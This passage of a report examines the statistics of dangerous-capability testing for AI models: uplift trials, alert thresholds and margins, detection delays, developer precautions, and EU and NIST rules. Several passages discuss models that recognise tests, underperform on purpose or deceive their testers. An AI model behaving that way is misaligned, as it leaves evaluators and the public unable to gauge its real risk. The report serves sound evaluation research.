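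Testing the same people with and without the model removes much of the variation between individuals. If the correlation between a person's scores is 0.5, testing 13 people both ways can reveal an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, which would take 50 people if they were split between two arms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used this design for ten of its 57 novices, who answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. Overall, novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

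The interval is narrow enough to show a large benefit on these questions, which participants answered on a computer. But the ten participants may not represent novices in general, however many questions they answered. They may also have used what they learned from the model on later questions they answered without it, which would make the benefit look smaller. In a trial about weapons, this design exposes fewer people to hazardous material but exposes each of them to more of it.

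*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two trials that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That is plausible, and the intervals for laboratory work (0.74 to 2.62) and digital analysis (2.63 to 6.87) do not overlap. But the trials measured different kinds of success, so a developer could not use the digital result to predict laboratory performance.

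The 1.42 estimate came from Bayesian pooling, which uses results from tasks with many successes to help estimate the effect on tasks with few. Pooling works well if the model's effect is similar across tasks. If the model helps a lot with one rare and dangerous step but little with the others, pooling pulls the estimate for that step down towards the rest and can produce a false negative. It can also produce a false positive for a step where the model helps little, if the model helps a lot with the others. Because Hong and colleagues chose their pooled analysis after the results were in, a new trial that registered the same analysis beforehand would provide stronger evidence.

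All these methods measure what participants achieved with the model, which may be less than the model could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often outscored novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the model alone and both together, with confidence intervals. Readers could then see whether the model scores much higher alone than with people, which would suggest that better-trained users might get more out of it.

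### Judging the interval against a danger level

An evaluator who knows what size of uplift would be dangerous can compare the whole interval with that level, as in a non-inferiority trial. For a typical task in the laboratory trial, the pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62 would rule out a dangerous uplift if the danger level were a tripling, but would be inconclusive if it were a doubling. If the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 is about 13%. Under the release rule, that probability would justify releasing the models without further safeguards only if the loss ratio were below about seven.

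Ruling out a danger level also takes a large sample. If 6.6% of participants succeed in both arms, showing that the model adds less than 6.6 percentage points takes roughly 175 people per arm, with a 5% limit on false negatives and an 80% chance of clearing a model that gives no help. The method's main risk is a badly chosen danger level. As with any margin, the evaluator needs to set the level before seeing the results.

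Gupta and colleagues ran a trial with 527 participants and set the threshold for material uplift in advance. In each of four weapon domains, one arm planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it and then revised the plan with the model's help the next day. The model counted as giving material uplift in a domain if at least one measure showed a statistically significant gain, after a Bonferroni correction, of at least 10% of the scale. The gain had to appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this threshold.

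Requiring both gains is justified because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come simply from having more time. But the rule makes it easier for models near the danger level to pass. If the true gain on a measure is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed gain falls below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. If the two comparisons were independent, that measure would meet the size requirement in both only a quarter of the time, even before the significance test. A rule designed to limit false negatives would instead flag the model unless the upper end of the interval was below 10%.

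After the developer added safeguards for the radiological domain, the model no longer exceeded the limits in a follow-up test. Because the rule often misses gains near the limit, the follow-up is weaker evidence than a test that ruled out a gain of 10%.

The problem is clearest in very small trials. Suppose a trial has ten people in each arm, and eight score zero in one arm and nine in the other. The median is zero in both arms, so a developer might conclude that there was no material uplift. But an arm's median would still be zero if four of its ten people succeeded. If one person scored above zero in one arm, six would have to do so in the other for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test.

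Small trials can still show where participants get stuck and help researchers design a larger trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study that was too small for statistically significant results, but its researchers valued the chance to watch how people worked with the model.

Stricter significance thresholds would make false negatives more common in harm tests that cannot recruit more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims and also advises researchers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals. The strict threshold is appropriate when a company wants to advertise its model's benefits. Applied one-sided to the laboratory trial, it would raise the number of people needed to detect a doubling from about 250 per arm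 to about 470. An evaluator who follows the guidelines in a harm test should therefore pay more attention to the upper end of the confidence interval than to whether the result is significant.

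## How thresholds and margins enter release decisions

Nobody could judge the uplift trials' confidence intervals without first setting a danger level, and other capability tests need one too. Developers often also set a lower alert threshold, a test score at which they take further action, such as adding safeguards or running harder tests. The distance between the two is the margin, and its size largely determines whether the developer will get more false negatives or more false positives.

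### From a test score to a danger level

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they test it on proxy tasks, such as the hacking exercises in the AI Security Institute's "inability" argument. They can justify their choice of exercises with expert opinion or experiments.

A poor choice of exercises can cause either error. If the exercises are harder than the real attack, or leave out an easier route to the same result, a dangerous model may score low. If they are easier, an acceptable model may score high. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that solves 60% of a standard set of tasks will probably solve about 60% of other tasks from that set, but attackers do not choose their tasks from it.

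When a model scores just below the danger threshold, even a small error could make a dangerous model look safe. The tests may not fully measure the risky ability, the threshold may be too high, or the model may be underperforming. The developer then needs another argument for release, usually that safeguards will prevent misuse.

### What a margin costs

Suppose evaluators test a model on 100 independent hacking exercises and believe it is dangerous if users can get it to solve 60% of such exercises. They expect attackers to achieve a solve rate 10 percentage points higher than testers do, and better tools to add another 5 points before the next test. On average, a model that will reach 60% in use therefore scores 45% in the test, while one that will reach 45% in use, which the evaluators consider acceptable, scores 30%.

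| Alert threshold (exercises solved) | Margin | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 points | 99.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 50 | 10 points | 82% | Under 0.1% |
| 45 | 15 points | 46% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 20 points | 13% | 2.1% |
| 35 | 25 points | 1.7% | 16% |
| 30 | 30 points | 0.1% | 54% |

A margin of 15 points matches the expected gap between the test and real use, but the dangerous model still passes the test nearly half the time because sampling error often puts its score just below 45. The margin therefore has to cover sampling error too. With a 10% prior probability of danger, the best threshold in the table is 40 if the loss ratio is 1 and 35 if it is 100.

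With more exercises, the part of the margin that covers sampling error can shrink. A threshold of 40% on 1,000 exercises would miss the dangerous model less than 0.1% of the time. The other 15 points would still be needed, and they are guesses. If attackers gain 20 points over the testers instead of 10, the dangerous model scores 35% on average and passes the 100-exercise test 83% of the time and the 1,000-exercise test more than 99.9% of the time. If attackers gain nothing over the testers, an acceptable model scores 40% and has a 54% chance of triggering the alert at 40, instead of 2.1%.

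The allowance for progress depends on how fast models improve and how often developers test them. Barnett and Thiergart warn that dangerous abilities may emerge before the next scheduled test if the margin is smaller than the developer thought. Progress can also come from better algorithms or later training, so a developer who schedules tests only by the computing power used in training could miss it. More frequent testing would help in these cases, but not if the milder ability meant to give warning appeared at the same time as the dangerous one, for example because a single improvement produced both.

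### False negatives that more trials cannot remove

No margin in the table would have covered the 66-point gain described earlier, which GPT-4 Turbo made with better supporting software. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything a model can do.

This conclusion is strongest for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found. For misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at eliciting the model's abilities. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. A developer that plans to publish the weights therefore needs a larger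 margin than one that will host the model. The margin also needs to be larger when the potential attackers are governments, which may put more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of what eight developers report about elicitation includes the example of giving a model five attempts at some tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The 20% figure would understate the risk if attackers can try repeatedly and recognise when they have succeeded.

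A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or perform below its ability for another reason. Running more exercises does not help, as the earlier example of undetectably harmful models showed, and adding different kinds of tests may not help much either. Kaur argues that if a model responds to every test with the same strategy, the evidence from all the tests together is limited to what that strategy reveals. Several reassuring results could then provide little more evidence than one.

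Some researchers have proposed training the model further to make it show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of good performance, but not for abilities that go beyond what people know. Evaluators can also give a model an apparent opportunity to do harm unobserved. They have found a problem if it takes the opportunity, but they learn much less if it doesn't, since it may have recognised the test.

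### How quickly tests catch a rising capability

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models imperfect testing of an AI system whose capabilities rise over time. It places danger on a single scale, where yₜ is the system's true level at time t. The estimate of that level, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. Tests never detect a level above yₜ, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

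The test sensitivity, r(u), is the rate at which tests detect the system's ability around level u. For the estimate to stay below a threshold y*, every test between y* and yₜ has to miss. A short stretch of the scale with length du produces a miss with probability 1 − r(u)du, and multiplying these probabilities over the whole range gives

P(no detection at or above y*) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y* to yₜ

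If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the chance of detecting that the system has crossed the threshold is

1 − exp( −k(yₜ − y*) )

When a system crosses the threshold, yₜ equals y* and the chance of detection is zero, so detection always comes late. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 and k is 0.2 per point. The chance of detection then reaches 95% only when the system is 15 points past the threshold, and the estimate is about 5 points too low on average. A developer who wants a 95% chance of an alert by the time a system reaches the danger level should therefore set the alert threshold 15 points below that level.

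The delay is much longer if the developer has few difficult tests. The next table compares uniform tests with a set whose sensitivity falls to 0.02 above level 80, for a system whose true level is 100.

| | Sensitivity of 0.2 throughout | Sensitivity of 0.02 above level 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate | 5 points | 20 points |
| Chance of detecting that the system has passed 80 | 98% | 33% |
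| Chance of detecting that it has passed 90 | 86% | 18% |

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between harder tests and tests close to the current capability estimate, so that developers can track steady progress and notice sooner when a model crosses a threshold. They attribute poor detection partly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and partly to competition between AI companies, which can discourage investment in tests or stop people from acting on the results.

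The model is more useful for seeing where tests are lacking than for calculating a real detection rate. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the distribution accurately will usually be difficult. The formula also multiplies the chances of separate misses, so it overstates the detection rate if one weakness in elicitation makes many tests miss together. The model can't show how many acceptable systems an early alert would flag, because the estimate there can never be too high.

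### Acting before the danger is proved

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called the ASL-3 Standard, although it had not established that the model needed them. The protections aim to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company had begun preparing them because it expected that later models might.

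The tests for biological risks included expert red-teaming, virology tasks, and trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out enough uplift to require ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the decision to activate them as precautionary, and says that the company may remove or adjust the protections if it concludes that the model has not passed the threshold.

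Under this rule, an inconclusive result is a reason to add safeguards, which means more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. Whether that is sensible depends on how much loss the safeguards cause. In the earlier example, safeguards prevent 99% of the harm and cause a loss of 0.2 units when applied to an acceptable model, while withholding that model causes a loss of one unit. If the loss ratio is 100, the safeguards reduce the loss from releasing a dangerous model from 100 units to one. They are then worth adding if the probability of danger is above about 0.2%, but withholding the model is better than releasing it with safeguards only if that probability is above 44%. Being unable to rule out danger can therefore justify adding effective safeguards without justifying withholding the model.

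Anthropic also ruled out the need for even more advanced protections for Claude Opus 4. The dangerous mistake here would be a false negative, and its probability depends on the number of trials and on how much evidence the company required to reach that conclusion. Kaur's review found that developers rarely publish exact counts, so readers can seldom estimate such probabilities.

OpenAI has taken similar precautions, which also favour false positives over false negatives. It designated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" capability without being certain that they had reached that level. It also said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra, and later gave the model that designation. If that designation was correct, the early warning was not a false positive, but one case does not show how often such warnings are right.

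When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, outsiders can't judge how likely the danger is. The phrase could describe a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous or one with a 60% chance, and it is also true of a model that nobody has tested. The developer could make the statement much more informative by adding the number of trials and the upper confidence bound.

### Easy tests and movable thresholds

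A common criticism of alert thresholds is that easy tests flag models that pose little danger. A model may know a great deal of virology, for example, and still be unable to help a novice with laboratory work. An easy test can still be good for clearing models, but a score above its threshold is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 60% of acceptable ones exceed the alert threshold on a knowledge test. If the prior probability of danger is 10%, a score below the threshold lowers it to 0.3%, but a score above the threshold raises it only to about 15%.

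That is a reasonable design for a cheap first test if a harder one is ready. Otherwise, the developer must either take costly precautions on weak evidence or ignore the alert. Developers who respond by making each new test slightly harder may face the same choice with every generation of models. It would be better to agree in advance on a realistic test hard enough that passing it would justify costly precautions, though such a test may take a long time to build.

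Another criticism is that developers can reinterpret their thresholds as models approach them. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of changing a commitment around the release of Claude Opus 4. A commenter asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had, and whether the difference meant that the company had technically kept its original commitment. A provisional status can leave it unclear which of a company's promises apply.

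Developers can also keep a threshold but change what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May 2025, the same month it released the model. The revision excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 Standard for security has to address. This weakened the policy, but in March the company had added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also published a log of the changes, so outsiders can judge them.

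In the hacking example, suppose the alert threshold is 40 and a model solves 42 exercises. The developer re-examines the test, decides that some exercises were too easy, and raises the threshold to 45. The developer may be right about the exercises, but if it would do this for any score between 40 and 44, its threshold is in effect 45. Its false negative rate is then 46%, rather than the 13% it may have promised.

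### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, has a safety chapter for the most advanced models. According to an unofficial copy of the full text by Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also apply a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and possible safeguard failures. They must describe this margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, but the code does not specify how large it should be.

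Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about, and minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. The code is much less specific about statistics. It requires "internal validity", meaning results that are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, but lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical power only as ways a developer might demonstrate this. It sets no minimum number of trials, no minimum power and no limit on false negatives or false positives. Developers can even estimate a risk in words such as "moderate".

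Providers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples can help officials understand how a test works, but they are almost useless for checking a low harm rate. If 1% of outputs are harmful, five random ones will all be harmless 95% of the time.

The code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on short capability benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, within a "negligible margin of error". On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 55% has about a one in four chance of scoring no higher than a model with a true accuracy of 50%, if chance affects the two scores independently. The code instructs signatories to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin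 for measurement errors. To apply that instruction properly, a developer would need a non-inferiority test with enough questions, but the code does not mention one.

In the United States, guidance from the standards agency NIST covers uncertainty in more detail, but developers don't have to follow it. NIST's report AI 800-3 warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. It recommends explicit statistical models and tries them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST says the statistical models measured uncertainty more efficiently than the simpler methods it compared them with. They also estimate each question's difficulty and show where the variation in scores comes from, which could help a developer decide whether to add more questions.

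A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to run automated benchmarks. NIST invited comments on it until 31 March 2026 and describes adoption as voluntary. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark measured. For a harm test, an exact confidence interval is better than the usual standard error, which is zero when the test finds no harm.

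### Reporting and fixing the error limits in advance

Kaur proposes a stricter standard, under which a developer would fill in a template for each type of harm before using a clean result as evidence of safety. The next table compares this standard with the EU code.

| | EU code | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | "Large enough" is an example of good practice | Exact numbers of independent trials and harmful outcomes |
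| Power | Measuring it is an example of good practice | Power to detect a difference chosen before the test |
| Uncertainty | Must inform the safety margin, in any suitable form | Exact 95% upper bound, plus one adjusted for similar prompts |
| Elicitation | At least state of the art | Success rates on a positive control and on an acceptable model |
| Tolerated error | No limit | Required strength of evidence, with the loss ratio and prior odds behind it |

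The developer would also state the strongest claim the test supports. For example, it takes 458 clean prompts to lower the odds of a 1% harm rate, compared with a 0.5% rate, by a factor of ten, and 915 to lower them by a factor of 100, so a developer with 520 clean prompts could claim only the first. If the harm rate of concern is 1 in 10,000, those 520 prompts support only the claim that the rate is probably below 1 in 174. When a harm is too rare to test this way, Kaur wants developers to say so and explain what other evidence they are relying on.

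Developers already have the counts and upper bounds that the template requires, but probably not everything else, although Kaur says that completing it is mostly a matter of reporting existing information. To measure how often a red-team campaign succeeds on a positive control and on an acceptable model, a developer has to run it many times on both. Developers must also report how closely the test prompts resemble each kind of real use, including attacks, for which there is little public data. A regulator could require the counts and bounds immediately and phase in the rest.

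Kaur compares AI testing with drug testing before the thalidomide disaster, when regulators treated small trials that found no side effects as evidence of safety. The failures that followed led to larger trials whose designers had to set out their plans in advance. An AI developer could similarly register, before testing, its alert threshold, its margin, its limits on false negatives and false positives, and what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

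Choosing the limits first also determines how large the test needs to be. In the hacking example, keeping both error rates below 5% takes about 120 exercises, with an alert if the model solves 45 or more. A developer who learns this before testing can add exercises or openly accept a higher error rate. After the results are in, either step may look like an attempt to change the verdict.

Testers may discover a problem with the plan, such as a broken exercise or a new elicitation method that makes the original margin look too small. The developer should then be able to correct the test, but should publish the verdict under both the original rule and the new one, so that others can see whether the correction changed the decision and in which direction.
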